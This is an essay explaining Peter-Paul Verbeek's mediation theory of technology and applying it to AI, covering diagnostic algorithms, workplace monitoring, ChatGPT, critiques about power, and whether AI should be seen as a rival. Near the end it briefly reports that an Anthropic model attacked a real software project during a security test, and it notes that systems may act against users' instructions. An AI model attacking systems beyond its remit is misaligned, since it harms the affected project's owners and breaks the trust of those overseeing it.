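# Peter-Paul Verbeek's Mediation Theory Applied to Artificial Intelligence

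## What is mediation theory?

Mediation theory, developed by the Dutch philosopher of technology Peter-Paul Verbeek, describes how technologies help shape how people perceive the world and act in it. Verbeek built it on postphenomenology, a school founded by the American philosopher Don Ihde that studies how particular technologies, such as telescopes, hearing aids and telephones, shape human experience. His main addition is an ethical argument. He argues that because technologies affect what people perceive and do, they also affect what people come to see as a moral question, so an ethics that looks only at human intentions is incomplete.

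Verbeek (b. 1970) was for many years a professor at the University of Twente and chaired UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's profile *Peter-Paul Verbeek*. In October 2022 he became rector magnificus, the academic head, of the University of Amsterdam. He left at the end of August 2026 to become president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, as the university announced in *UvA rector Peter-Paul Verbeek appointed president of the KNAW* (2026). His theory rests on two books: *What Things Do* (2005), which deals with perception and action, and *Moralizing Technology* (2011), which extends the analysis to moral reasoning. In *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, the philosopher Evan Selinger describes the later book as a sequel that supplements the earlier one without significantly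 revising it.

### The two views Verbeek rejects

Verbeek argues that a device can change what its users do even as it serves their purposes. *Materializing Morality* (Verbeek, 2006) gives the example of a microwave oven. People use it to prepare meals quickly, and the members of a household may end up regularly eating instant meals alone. This can happen without anyone intending it, and an assessment of only the oven's purpose and performance would miss it, because the oven worked as it should. Verbeek rejects the common view that technology is a neutral instrument and that its users deserve the praise or blame for what they do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view the neutrality thesis. Few philosophers of technology would now dispute his objection, since the opposing view, that technologies carry values, seems to be the majority position according to the encyclopedia.

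The other view treats technology as a power that alienates people from the world and from themselves. Karl Jaspers and Martin Heidegger gave it its classical form in the twentieth century, and Verbeek begins *What Things Do* by distinguishing his approach from theirs. He sees a related pattern in Jürgen Habermas's fear that "the system" was entering the "lifeworld" of ordinary human dealings, and in Heidegger's advice to use technology only where it is unavoidable. In *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (2008), Verbeek concedes that such thinkers recognize how close people and technologies have become. But he thinks they are wrong to separate humans from technologies and then give ethics the job of guarding the boundary.

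Against this, Verbeek uses an example from another Dutch philosopher, Gerard de Vries. When anaesthesia was new, critics condemned it on moral and theological grounds. Today it would be highly immoral to operate without it. The early critics would probably say that medicine had gone down a slippery slope, but Verbeek interprets the change as morality developing along with the technique. The example shows that moral standards can change with a technology, which makes them unreliable as a fixed barrier against it, but not that they always change for the better. Verbeek doesn't claim that they do, and he keeps duties, consequences and virtues as ways of judging what people do with their devices.

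### Human and world take shape together

Verbeek starts from the relation between people and their world, and explains both in terms of it. The idea comes from phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that studies how the world is present in human experience. Its central term is intentionality, which here means directedness rather than purpose. Seeing, for example, is always seeing something. Ihde pointed out that a device is very often part of this relation. In the model example, from Heidegger's early work, a person driving in a nail attends to the nail and notices the hammer only when it breaks. Verbeek keeps this example but rejects Heidegger's later pessimism about technology.

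Verbeek holds that a person and the world each get their particular character in the relation that a tool helps create between them. On the usual view, both are already formed and the tool only links them. A radio telescope, for example, detects radiation that no eye can see and translates it into an image astronomers can look at, so the image doesn't copy anything they could have perceived unaided. The telescope also makes its user an observer of things that people without one cannot observe.

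Mediation theory is about the world as people encounter it, so it does not claim that a telescope creates the star seen through it. Verbeek argues in *Cyborg intentionality* (2008) that the "world in itself" is out of reach by definition, because every attempt to grasp it turns it into a world for us.

### The human-technology relations

Ihde distinguished four kinds of relation between a person, a technology and the world, and wrote each as a short schema. The arrow shows the direction of the person's attention, a dash marks a connection, and brackets group parts that work as a unit. Verbeek later added three more relations. The table runs from the technology closest to the body to the one most spread out in the surroundings, and ends with augmentation, which combines two relations.

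| Relation | Schema | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion (Verbeek) | (human / technology) → world | a cochlear implant |
| Embodiment (Ihde) | (human − technology) → world | a pair of glasses |
| Hermeneutic (Ihde) | human → (technology − world) | a thermometer |
| Alterity (Ihde) | human → technology (− world) | a cash machine |
| Background (Ihde) | human (− technology − world) | the hum of air conditioning |
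| Immersion (Verbeek) | human ↔ technology / world | a hospital bed that detects a fall |
| Augmentation (Verbeek) | (human − technology) → world → (technology − world) | glasses that display facts about a building |

People who wear glasses look through them and stop noticing them, which is why the embodiment schema puts human and technology inside one bracket. A thermometer doesn't make its reader feel heat or cold but gives a value to interpret, so this relation is called "hermeneutic", which means concerned with interpretation. In an alterity relation, the person deals with the device itself, as if with another being, and pays less attention to the world. In a background relation, nobody pays attention to the device, though it still sets the conditions under which people attend to other things.

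These are types of use more than types of object. The same phone is close to an embodied device when pressed to the ear and something to read when it shows tomorrow's weather.

Verbeek added relations for devices that lay beyond either end of Ihde's scale. With an implant, nobody can cleanly separate the human share of an experience from the technical share, so in his notation a slash replaces the dash. (He called this the cyborg relation in 2008 and later renamed it "fusion.") At the other end, a room or a bed can register the people in it and respond to them, so the arrow points both ways. A University of Twente course text, FutureLearn's *Verbeek's theory of technological mediation*, describes a "persuasive mirror" designed for doctors' waiting rooms, which consists of a camera and a screen. Face recognition links the patient to a medical record, and the system then shows the patient's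 face as it will look in five years if the smoking or overeating continues. Augmentation covers devices such as Google Glass, whose wearers saw the street through the lens while also reading a display about it, and so had two fields of attention at once.

### Technological intentionality

Verbeek applies the word "intentionality" to devices as well as people, a usage that easily misleads. Technological intentionality is the way a technology is directed at some aspects of the world and not others. Ihde gives the example of a sound recorder. Two people talking in a café follow each other's words and barely hear the cups and chairs, but a recording of their conversation is full of those noises. The recorder has a different "directedness" towards sound than the speakers do, so anyone who listens to the tape hears the background noise that the speakers barely noticed.

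When a technology selects what people perceive, it always strengthens some aspects of the world and weakens others, which Ihde calls amplification and reduction. Verbeek notes that an infrared camera loses most of what the naked eye would see in a tree but shows whether the tree is healthy. To account for this, he proposed replacing the dash in the hermeneutic schema with a second arrow: human → (technology → world). The second arrow represents the device's own directedness toward the world, and the person is directed at its result. His example is the Dutch photographer Wouter Hooijmans, who leaves the shutter open for several hours by starlight. Passing animals and ripples on a lake disappear from the picture and only what lasts remains, showing a landscape that no human eye could see unaided.

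How a technology affects people depends on how they use it, and isn't fixed by the object alone. According to Verbeek, the telephone and the typewriter began as equipment for people who were hard of hearing or blind, and became general tools of communication and writing only because people used them that way. Ihde calls this multistability, meaning that one device can have several stable uses, with different effects on what its users notice.

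To describe how artifacts shape action, Verbeek borrows from the French scholars Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour, who say that artifacts, like plays, contain "scripts". A speed bump has the script "slow down", and it works through what it would do to a car's shock absorbers rather than through meaning, as a road sign does. Artifacts invite some actions and inhibit others, just as they amplify some parts of what people perceive and reduce others. Verbeek's favourite design example is a couch by Sigrid Smits. Its velour has a stitched pattern that is invisible at first and emerges with wear, which gives owners a reason to keep the couch as it ages. Selinger stresses that neither Verbeek nor Latour thinks the couch literally says anything, and that the script works only where the surrounding culture supports it. For example, a disposable cup might have the script "save me" in a society that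 prized plastic.

### The ultrasound scan

Verbeek's fullest case study is the ultrasound scan doctors offer during pregnancy. When he published it in 2008, Dutch doctors offered two. The first, between the tenth and twelfth week, dated the pregnancy and measured the thickness of the back of the fetus's neck, which is used, usually with a blood test, to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at twenty weeks, checked the whole body for defects. Its timing mattered because Dutch law permitted abortion under certain conditions until the twenty-fourth week.

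In Ihde's terms, the scan sets up a hermeneutic relation. The machine turns reflected sound waves into a picture, which parents and doctors read. Verbeek asks what this translation adds and removes. At eleven weeks a fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it can look the size of a newborn. The mother's body drops out of the image, so the fetus seems to float free, as if already born. The scan can also reveal the fetus's sex, which lets the parents start using a name. Verbeek argues that all this leads people to treat the fetus as a separate person, so it is unsurprising that the first printout often goes into the baby album.

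The same picture presents the fetus as a possible patient. Software measures its body and places it on scales of normality and risk. Parents might now prevent conditions they once discovered at birth, and the pregnancy becomes a medical process that calls for monitoring. Professionals now know things about the fetus that the mother doesn't, and it becomes easier to regard her as an environment for the fetus, possibly a harmful one. Fathers, however, tend to feel more involved, and employers more readily give them a few hours off for a scan than for a visit to the midwife.

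For Verbeek, the scan's most important effect is that it makes parents decide about the life of their child. Knowledge of a defect may encourage an abortion, while the sight of a small person on the screen may discourage one. Declining the scan is also a decision, and a conspicuous one where nearly everybody accepts. Even parents who want only a due date will find it hard not to study the practitioner's face for a sign about the nape measurement. Certainty required a further test, amniocentesis, which samples fluid from the womb and by Verbeek's figures caused a miscarriage in about one case in 250. He observes that for many couples, ruling out Down's syndrome apparently mattered more than the risk of losing a healthy child.

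Verbeek's account of what the ultrasound image shows and hides is easy to check against any sonogram. His claims about consequences have weaker support. He says only that the twenty-week scan "appears" to have increased abortions for milder defects such as a harelip, and he cites a single 2006 item in the newspaper *Trouw*. His argument doesn't depend on this increase, because it concerns which choices parents face, not how they choose. Verbeek also had personal experience of such scans. A review in Public Discourse, which finds his analysis morally inadequate but many of his observations astute, quotes his recollection that a scan had "reorganized the relations between our unborn child and ourselves".

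Parents still have choices in this account. They can ask only for the due date, or accept a risk estimate to prepare for a child with health problems but refuse amniocentesis. They can also deliberately choose to have every test, or decline them all. Verbeek draws here on the late work of Michel Foucault, who treated ethics as the way people shape themselves into a certain kind of moral subject. On this reading, people can be free even though things shape them, because freedom lies in how they relate to those things.

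### Why mediated morality needs no machine minds

Verbeek argues that technology mediates morality in more than one way. It affects conduct, as when a speed bump slows a driver who has not thought about children crossing. It affects decisions, as the scan does, and it can affect the values people use to make them, as anaesthesia did. *Postphenomenology and Ethics* (2023), a later textbook chapter, covers all of these and adds that technologies can challenge the concepts people reason with.

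None of this requires the scanner to want or believe anything. Its directedness comes from how it is built to emit sound, register echoes and display them in a form that makes a neck easy to measure. It has moral weight because of the setting in which it is used. Without the parents, the clinic, the possibility of treatment and the legal time limit, the same image would not present anyone with a decision. This is why Verbeek locates moral intentions in people and technologies together.

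Aaron Smith disagrees with Verbeek on this point. He argued in 2003 that there is always a human "prime mover", however complicated the situation and even if that person is hard to find. Verbeek replies that holding on to the prime mover fails to take the moral importance of technology seriously. The two are partly answering different questions. Smith asks who can bear responsibility for an action, while Verbeek asks how the person came to face that choice with those options. A couple may be fully responsible for what they decide after a scan, even though the scan is the reason they had to decide.

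Philosophers disagree about whether artifacts therefore share in moral agency, and Verbeek stops short of Latour's full symmetry between humans and things. The basic claim doesn't depend on the answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can hold that technologies invite some actions and inhibit others, and are to that extent not neutral, without calling them moral agents.

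## How do AI systems shape what people perceive, interpret and decide?

An ultrasound scanner leaves most of the interpreting to doctors and parents, although its software already compares the fetus with normal measurements. Many AI systems do far more of the interpreting. They label an image, rank job applicants or write an answer, and the user starts from the result. A mediation analysis examines how both the scanner and these AI systems change the relation between people and the world. With AI, it helps to follow the output through three steps: the system selects some features of the world and displays a result, a person interprets the result, and that interpretation informs a decision.

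The main novelty of machine learning is that a program derives its own selection rule from a large set of examples, such as scans that doctors have already labelled. With a thermometer, the maker decides what it responds to and draws the scale. A generative system like ChatGPT goes further by producing new sentences from patterns in its training text.

*AI and education at the UvA*, from the UvA Teaching & Learning Centre, summarizes a 2023 lecture in which Verbeek described ChatGPT as a technology that only predicts what would most logically come next, so its answer depends heavily on what the user types. He added, laughing, that people have to understand how AI understands the world, and that AI has to learn how people understand it. With a thermometer, only the user has to learn anything, namely how to read the scale. With a chatbot, users can misjudge what an answer is based on, and the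 system can answer a question they did not mean to ask. In the terms of Verbeek's own theory, "understands" can stand for technological intentionality and need not imply a mind.

### Machine learning in medical diagnosis

Medical diagnosis shows how the three steps connect. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* (Bas de Boer and Olya Kudina, 2022) examines it by combining mediation theory with a related approach, technomoral change. Technomoral change studies how moral norms shift over the years as new technologies arrive, mainly to inform policy, while mediation theory looks at how particular people deal with a technology now. Both highlight what Tsjalling Swierstra and Hedwig te Molder call soft impacts, such as changes in a doctor's role or in what counts as good care. Hard impacts, by contrast, are measurable effects such as the rate of misdiagnosis.

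De Boer and Kudina's study is a conceptual analysis. They reinterpreted concerns published mostly by medical specialists and computer scientists as signs of changing norms. They sorted these concerns into epistemic ones (about medical knowledge), existential ones (about how people understand their roles) and legal ones. Because they observed no doctors or patients, they can identify what might change but not how often it does.

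Selection begins with the data that developers use to train the model, before a doctor sees anything. IBM trained Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, on data from a single New York hospital with generally affluent patients. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed that its recommendations were biased towards American prescribing habits, whereas Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects. They had to reinterpret its suggestions for their own patients, and they did not save the time and money that IBM had projected. A diagnostic model trained on one kind of patient could go wrong in the same way.

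A second epistemic concern is that doctors often cannot see how the system reached the output they are interpreting, although medicine expects them to be able to retrace the reasoning behind a diagnosis. De Boer and Kudina point out that the remedy depends on whether anyone understands the model. If developers understand it but doctors don't, developers owe doctors an explanation, and doctors need enough training to follow it. If nobody can trace the model's steps, hospitals must either give up a promising technique or accept an influence on diagnosis that they can't inspect.

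The philosopher Alex John London defends the use of opaque medical AI, arguing that patients suffer when the demand for explanations takes priority over careful empirical testing. Other defenders of medical AI add that human doctors are opaque too. This is a strong argument for using a system that performs well across many patients, but it is less helpful to a doctor who disagrees with the system about a particular patient.

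With that disagreement, interpretation turns into decision and the existential concerns arise. Doctors may find it hard to justify overruling the system, begin to distrust their own judgment, and gradually lose the skill they would need to check it. The University of Twente's course text, FutureLearn's *How to use the mediation theory with AI*, more hopefully suggests that doctors can learn from systems that often detect more in an image than they do, and may have more time for the whole patient. De Boer and Kudina doubt that saved time will automatically go to patients. They cite electronic health records, which were also meant to make care more efficient but left some doctors feeling anxious and disenfranchised.

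The system also changes what patients have to do. It works from quantifiable data, so patients must speak up about anything the data leave out, such as how the illness affects their daily life. De Boer and Kudina observe that this task, which developers often describe as empowering, may be a burden, especially as many patients already feel that doctors play down what they tell them. Developers also take part in diagnosis indirectly, because their design choices affect how easily a doctor can question the result.

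This spread of responsibility raises legal concerns. Patients can seek compensation through several areas of law, including malpractice and product liability, but a system that contributes to a diagnosis fits none of them neatly. The legal scholars Jason Chung and Amanda Zink propose treating it like a medical student who works under a supervising physician. They admit that patients almost never sue students over a wrong diagnosis, so the supervising doctor would probably still carry the liability. Another problem arises if a system that keeps learning from new data infers that a patient is a danger to others. The doctor may then feel obliged to warn those people, and lose the patient's trust by doing so.

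Like the ultrasound scan, diagnostic AI creates a decision that did not exist before the technology. Parents who are offered a scan have to decide whether to have it, and a doctor who receives a machine's diagnosis has to decide whether to overrule it. The line between soft and hard impacts is also less firm than the terms suggest. De Boer and Kudina note that doctors who doubt their own abilities and defer to a system may end up harming patients, and a trial could measure that harm.

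### Three levels of moral significance

Verbeek has ranked such effects by how deeply they affect morality. His slides for the International Atomic Energy Agency, *Guidance Ethics as Enabling Infrastructure*, list three levels. The lowest is the moral quality of a technology's impact, which an impact assessment examines. The second is the impact on moral agency, meaning the actions and decisions that a technology mediates. The highest is the impact on morality itself, because technologies also mediate the frameworks people use to judge. The slides give only headings for these levels, but each has examples in workplace monitoring.

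Employers can now use AI to analyse workers' facial expressions and choice of words, and to estimate from them productivity, wellbeing, commitment and chances of future success. FutureLearn takes this example from *Valued at Work*, a report by the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society. Employers may learn things that workers never chose to share and possibly don't know about themselves. The loss of privacy and the employer's greater power belong to the level of impact. Moral agency is involved when a manager judges people by their scores, or when workers change their behaviour in response to nudges and notifications. At the level of moral frameworks, a workplace may develop new norms about productivity and a different idea of how much privacy people should expect.

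The course text describes these as possible effects and does not measure them. Still, the example shows why an impact assessment alone could mislead. An assessor who asks whether monitoring violates workers' expectations of privacy assumes that those expectations stay the same. If monitoring lowers them, a survey some years later might find fewer complaints even though employers collect more data.

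Verbeek has described a change of this kind in his own profession. He and Kudina edit the *Journal of Human-Technology Relations*, which they launched just as ChatGPT became popular. In their first editorial, *Theorizing and criticizing human-technology relations* (Kudina and Verbeek, 2023), they wrote that ChatGPT had forced academics to review what academic integrity means and why it matters. The journal decided to list only humans as authors, since only humans can answer for the work, and to require contributors to explain whether and how they used AI.

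On the level of impact, the obvious worry is that someone might submit machine-written work as their own. The new rules also affect agency, since every contributor now has to decide what help is acceptable and account for it. The framework changed too, though less than in the case of anaesthesia. Academics valued honesty about authorship before ChatGPT, but at this journal honesty now includes a statement about software. The example is small and comes from editors describing their own policy, but it shows that a new technology can change what a value requires people to do, even when they still hold that value.

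### What changes when machines classify and generate

Other scholars have asked whether the theory needs new concepts for AI. For systems that classify, the most useful suggestion comes from Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material*. They start from the fact that a machine-learning model is probabilistic. Its input may be noisy, and the pattern it has learned is only one of several that would fit the training data. That pattern may also fit badly in a setting that differs from the training setting.

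Benjamin and colleagues' main example is a home security camera that recognizes people. The camera can't tell its owner's porch from the neighbour's, and it may mistake a portrait on the side of a delivery truck for a person. They write its directedness as "recognition → [world]", where the square brackets mean that training has already divided the world into things the camera is likely to recognize. They use the term pattern leakage for what results, when a model's patterns begin to alter the world they are supposed to represent. A false detection can become an event in the household, and if it feeds back into the system, it may make the same detection more likely. The idea is based on four design projects, one of them a work of fiction about workers whose brain signals moderate online images, so it describes a plausible mechanism rather than a measured effect. It still extends Ihde's account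 of amplification and reduction, in which a sound recorder amplifies real background noise, to cases where a classifier reports a person who isn't there.

In *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations*, Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024) argue that ChatGPT itself interprets. A thermometer's liquid expands and only the person reading it gives the change a meaning, whereas ChatGPT has to process the prompt, relate it to patterns from its training data and fit its answer to the user's language and apparent purpose. They write this relation as "I → ChatGPT → (data-)world". The notation closely resembles Verbeek's double arrow for long-exposure photography, but here the second arrow marks interpretation as well as the device's directedness.

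They call their argument speculative, and its weak point is the step from output to interpretation. They treat text that is meaningful enough for everyday use as sufficient evidence that ChatGPT takes part in making meaning. Someone who thinks interpretation requires experience of the world will not accept that. But the contrast with the thermometer holds either way, because two people who ask a chatbot about the same event may get different accounts of it, rather than the same reading. Mykhailov (2025), in *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"*, reports a related argument by Stefania Matei that a language model, unlike an encyclopedia with its fixed entries, can tailor its version of the past to the user's preferences and earlier conversations.

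It then becomes unclear whose intentions an answer expresses. *Humanizing Artificial Intelligence* (Possati, 2023) introduces a chapter in which the Italian philosopher Roberto Redaelli classes AI systems as moral mediators in Verbeek's sense. His later article, *Intentionality gap and preter-intentionality in generative artificial intelligence* (Redaelli, 2025), describes an "intentionality gap", meaning that it is increasingly difficult to trace what these systems do back to what their developers or users intended. He calls their behaviour preter-intentional, from the Latin for "beyond", because it incorporates human intentions and also exceeds them. For example, a chatbot's reply reflects the developers' training choices and the user's question, but neither had that particular reply in mind. Redaelli denies that this is just another name for unintended consequences. The microwave oven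 had the unintended consequence of leading households to eat alone, but it still heated food exactly as its designers planned, whereas a chatbot's output itself goes beyond what was planned.

The setting also affects how people read these outputs. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025) point out in *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment* that ChatGPT runs on the same phones and computers people have used for years, and that its novelty lies in how closely it imitates the habits of digital conversation. Mykhailov notes that users respond with greetings and politeness, so they are reading information and dealing with a quasi-other at the same time. Mykhailov also concedes that postphenomenology still lacks a systematic approach to AI, particularly to language models. The concepts above support that judgment, since each describes a real feature of some systems but nobody has yet combined them into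 one account.

### The objection about power

Almost all of these analyses begin with one person and one device. Critics have long argued that this leaves out the institutions that own technologies and impose them on others. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, review this objection before answering it. The philosopher David Kaplan warned in 2009 that postphenomenology risks remaining "naïve to power" if it ignores political economy and history. Andrew Feenberg, a critical theorist of technology, wanted the analysis to cover humans in the plural. In workplace monitoring, for example, a description of how an employee experiences her productivity score can be accurate and still omit who bought the system, who can see the score and who can dismiss her because of it.

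Some sympathetic scholars accept part of the criticism. *Fitting the Particular and the General* (Kudina and Verbeek, 2024) reports a proposal to add groups to the theory by Andrej Dameski and colleagues, who studied passengers getting on and off trains. They found that the layout of platform and train affects both which crowds form and what each traveller experiences. Adding groups addresses the narrow focus on individuals but not the issue of ownership, since a crowd on a platform has no more control over the station than a single passenger.

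Verbeek himself replied in a 2013 article on Feenberg, questioning the view of power behind the objection. According to the abstract, reprinted by Foucault News (2013), Feenberg sets oppression against liberation and so treats power as a threat from outside. Verbeek draws instead on the late Foucault, for whom power consists of the relations in which people become the subjects they are. On this view, no self exists apart from technology that could resist it. Verbeek proposes replacing resistance with a "critical and creative accompaniment" of technological developments. Setting employer against worker misses how monitoring can exert this kind of power. An employee who checks her score every day may come to think of herself as productive or unproductive in the system's terms, without any order from a manager.

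Longo and Kudina extend the reply using examples of people who ask ChatGPT to describe them. One blogger found that the result "sounded like me without being about me". A journalist who wanted an image of his life first had to correct the system, which had mistaken him for a photographer. In a Reddit thread where users compared their descriptions, one joked that his fitted "basically everyone on Reddit". Longo and Kudina find that people in such cases first enjoy being recognized, then become irritated by mistakes, then compare results publicly, and finally form new habits and expectations. Following Hannah Arendt, they hold that politics takes place where people appear to one another and judge what they see. They therefore consider a seemingly private exchange with a chatbot already political, because its language comes from a shared world and people often share the results publicly.

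Longo and Kudina also argue that critics look for politics in the wrong place when they demand access to an algorithm's code. Published code may mean nothing to the public, while Uber drivers have learned to exploit surge pricing without seeing the algorithm. The Watson case only partly supports this argument. Taiwanese oncologists noticed the bias from the recommendations alone, as Longo and Kudina would expect. But explaining the bias and identifying who could correct it required knowing how the system was built, specifically its reliance on one New York hospital. Longo and Kudina allow for this, since they want studies of how people use AI to accompany audits of models and data.

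The reply largely succeeds against the charge of individualism. Longo and Kudina rely on a handful of blog posts, press articles and online comments, one researcher's account of writing with GPT-4, and a study of poetry sessions with ChatGPT. This material can't show how common the behaviour is, but a few clear cases are enough to show that individual use has a collective side. The reply is much weaker on ownership. A user who corrects a portrait changes one conversation, while the company that runs the model decides how it will describe everyone else. Longo and Kudina say that the system also adapts through retraining and feedback, but they don't show that any of these users' corrections changed it. The Reddit joke even suggests the opposite, since users could see that the descriptions were all alike but couldn't change them.

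The appeal to Foucault leaves a similar gap. People can shape one another through relations of power and still have very unequal control over those relations. To accompany a technology's development, they need some say in it. De Boer and Kudina admit that government agencies, insurers and large healthcare companies rarely consult doctors or patients before imposing new systems, but answer that doctors and patients can still use those systems critically without waiting for these organizations to change. That is realistic for a doctor with the authority to overrule a diagnosis, but much less so for a monitored employee.

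Kudina and Verbeek recount in an editorial that the publisher of Verbeek's journal offered it generative AI tools for summarizing and editing articles. Some editors objected on grounds of privacy and creativity, and some feared corporate domination of knowledge. The journal agreed to a trial with three authors after establishing that the supplier's paid subscriptions kept manuscripts out of the training data. This settled the privacy concern, but they report no answer to the worry about corporate domination. Because the editors controlled the journal, they could debate the tools, set a condition and limit the trial. An employee may have none of these options, and a relational view of power does not by itself explain why.

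## Why does Verbeek reject the picture of AI as a rival?

An employee who fears dismissal over a productivity score has some reason to regard the monitoring system as an opponent. Verbeek thinks this is the wrong way to picture AI. He gave his reasons in the 2023 Amsterdam lecture, before an audience of 150 at an event on what ChatGPT meant for university teaching. He didn't number his steps, but in the recap by the UvA Teaching & Learning Centre they amount to this argument:

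1. AI looks like an "artificial agent" that takes over human tasks, so people often see it as a competitor.
2. People had similar fears about earlier technologies, such as writing.
3. Technologies have always been fundamental to human existence and thinking, and are part of what makes people human.
4. AI also connects people to the world, because it helps them understand it and act in it.
5. AI is therefore not opposed to humans.

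Verbeek still has concerns about AI. In the same lecture, he warned that ChatGPT's output seems human-written when it isn't, which blurs the distinction between real and unreal. He also wanted the university to identify the risks of AI and rethink how it tests students.

### What the history of writing can show

According to Verbeek, when writing emerged, people feared that they would no longer be able to remember anything. Plato even feared for truth, because readers could form their own image of his ideas without him there to explain them. People today rely on writing to study Plato. Comparing AI to writing is effective against one mistake, the belief that the human mind managed perfectly well alone until a technology intruded.

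The example of writing is weaker as a reason for confidence, because a single favourable case can't show how often fears about new technologies come true. The fears about writing also had some basis, since readers do misunderstand absent authors. With ChatGPT this problem takes a new form, because the text has no author who could have explained what it meant.

A larger difference is that a written text does nothing until someone reads it. In a 2023 lecture, Verbeek described ChatGPT as a technology that only predicts the next sentence, which kept it fairly close to writing. That was a reasonable simplification for the setting, although such models actually predict the next word or piece of a word. But it leaves out that developers can connect the predictions to other software. If the predicted text is a command, the software can run it and return the result, and the model then predicts the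 next command. By repeating this loop, a system can work through a long task without anyone reading the steps in between.

Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, describe what it is like to work with such systems. Their approach, AI phenomenology, examines how an encounter with AI felt as well as how well the system performed. In one of their studies, ten junior software engineers debugged code with Cursor, a tool that can do programming work itself, and five senior engineers then reviewed the code and the juniors' prompts. The engineers related to coding agents as collaborators that appear to reason and decide. The researchers call such an agent a "quasi-coworker" because it can implicitly make decisions about a company's software. They add that people can judge a rule-following tool by whether it carries out its instructions,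 but cannot fully specify in advance what a system that plans and initiates actions will do.

Verbeek could reply that the coding agent still connects the engineer to the software, and that his theory already includes the alterity relation, in which people treat a device as another being. Both points are correct, but connecting people to the world doesn't rule out competing with them. An estate agent connects buyers with sellers and competes with other estate agents. In the same way, a coding agent could connect a senior engineer to the company's software while doing work the company would otherwise give to a junior. So whether AI is a competitor depends partly on whose job is in question.

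A competitor need not be hostile, and "opponent" can also mean something that works against people's aims. The history of writing doesn't help with that possibility. A real case occurred in July 2026, when an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a security test.

### Is "not an opponent" a description or advice?

Verbeek seems to reject the picture of AI as a rival both because it misdescribes technology and because it may be less useful in practice. In *Technology design as experimental ethics* (2013), he criticizes what he calls the "opposition model", which sets humanity against technology and asks ethicists to judge which technologies are acceptable. He compares being against technology to being against gravity or language, which form the basis of human existence. He also writes that the model "might not be the most productive" one for changing undesirable combinations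 of humans and technologies.

As a description, the claim is most convincing about technology in general. It doesn't automatically extend to every device, as the comparison with language shows. It makes little sense to be against language, but anyone can object to a particular lie, even though the liar uses the same language that shaped the victim's mind. Likewise, humans may owe much of their nature to tools and still face a particular system that works against them. Verbeek says that not all relations with technology are equally desirable and that people can still reject one. If so, the long history of human dependence on tools cannot settle whether a given AI system is an opponent, and answering that question requires examining the system itself.

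Verbeek does allow for one kind of struggle. He takes the idea from Heidegger's discussion of a Van Gogh painting of peasant shoes, in which the paint and the shoes that emerge from it depend on each other, and neither oppresses the other. The image suits materials better than AI agents, since paint, unlike an AI agent, does not act on its own.

Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, starts from Freud's list of scientific blows to human pride: Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and psychoanalysis denied that the conscious mind is fully in charge. The philosopher Gerhard Vollmer later added computers. Pavanini argues that AI makes people feel diminished only if they believe that technology had no part in forming the abilities they are proud of. If he is right, Verbeek's premise about human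 nature matters, because someone who thinks that tools helped make human thought what it is has less reason to feel insulted when a tool does some of it.

This is a good explanation of hurt pride, but people also fear losing their work or their control over events. Pavanini mentions the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a pause in AI experiments and warned of nonhuman minds that might "replace us". Being replaced would harm people whatever they believed about the origins of their intelligence. A translator, for example, loses income when commissions go to software.

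Pavanini also questions whether postphenomenology is consistent with its own premise that humans and technologies constitute one another. Its analyses of implants and similar devices seem to start from something exclusively human that technology mediates only afterwards. He proposes using the work of Peter Sloterdijk and Bernard Stiegler to extend the premise, so that it covers technology's role in human evolution as well as in human experience. Even this stronger premise concerns how humans came to be what they are, and does not settle how a new AI system will affect them.

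The advice to see AI as "not an opponent" should be judged by how well it works in practice. It suited the Amsterdam lecture well. Verbeek observed that students were already using ChatGPT on a massive scale, so teachers who saw it only as a rival risked spending their effort on keeping it out instead of redesigning their exams. But users of a system that may act against their instructions may need the kind of precautions people take against an opponent. By Verbeek's own standard of productiveness, the opposition model could then be the better one.

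### Who acts when people and machines act together?

Verbeek rejects the picture of AI as a rival by arguing that people, like machines, don't act alone. This argument is less familiar than the claim that machines cannot be agents.

Moral agency is usually thought to require intentionality and freedom. *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* (Arzroomchilar and Novotný, 2018) explains how Verbeek distributes both across people and artifacts. When someone admires a view through binoculars, the intentionality, or directedness towards the view, belongs to the person and the binoculars together. Freedom, for Verbeek, is always partial, because people's era, surroundings and tools limit what they can choose. Artifacts also have effects that nobody chose. Energy-saving bulbs were so cheap to run that people began to light gardens they had previously left dark, and energy consumption eventually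 rose. Verbeek concludes that humans and technologies have moral agency only in combination. If he is right, the picture of AI as a rival is mistaken, because it depends on humans and AI being complete, separate agents.

Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, want to reserve the term "moral agent" for humans. One of their examples is a recruitment program that Amazon developed and later abandoned. It marked down résumés that included the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Fritz and colleagues accept much of Verbeek's description of such a case, in which the program affects how recruiters see an applicant and then whom they hire. They acknowledge that he holds designers responsible, but object that his theory gives him no basis for doing so. If intention, freedom and responsibility all emerge from the interaction between people and technology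 as a whole, nobody can assign them to a particular person. They also find the account circular, because the interaction that is supposed to produce agents needs free human beings to start it.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the shaping happens over time. Children learn to speak from adults who learned the same way, and this isn't circular because each generation learns from an earlier one. Similarly, people shaped by older technologies design new ones, and they can reflect and choose as they do so without ever having been free of all technology.

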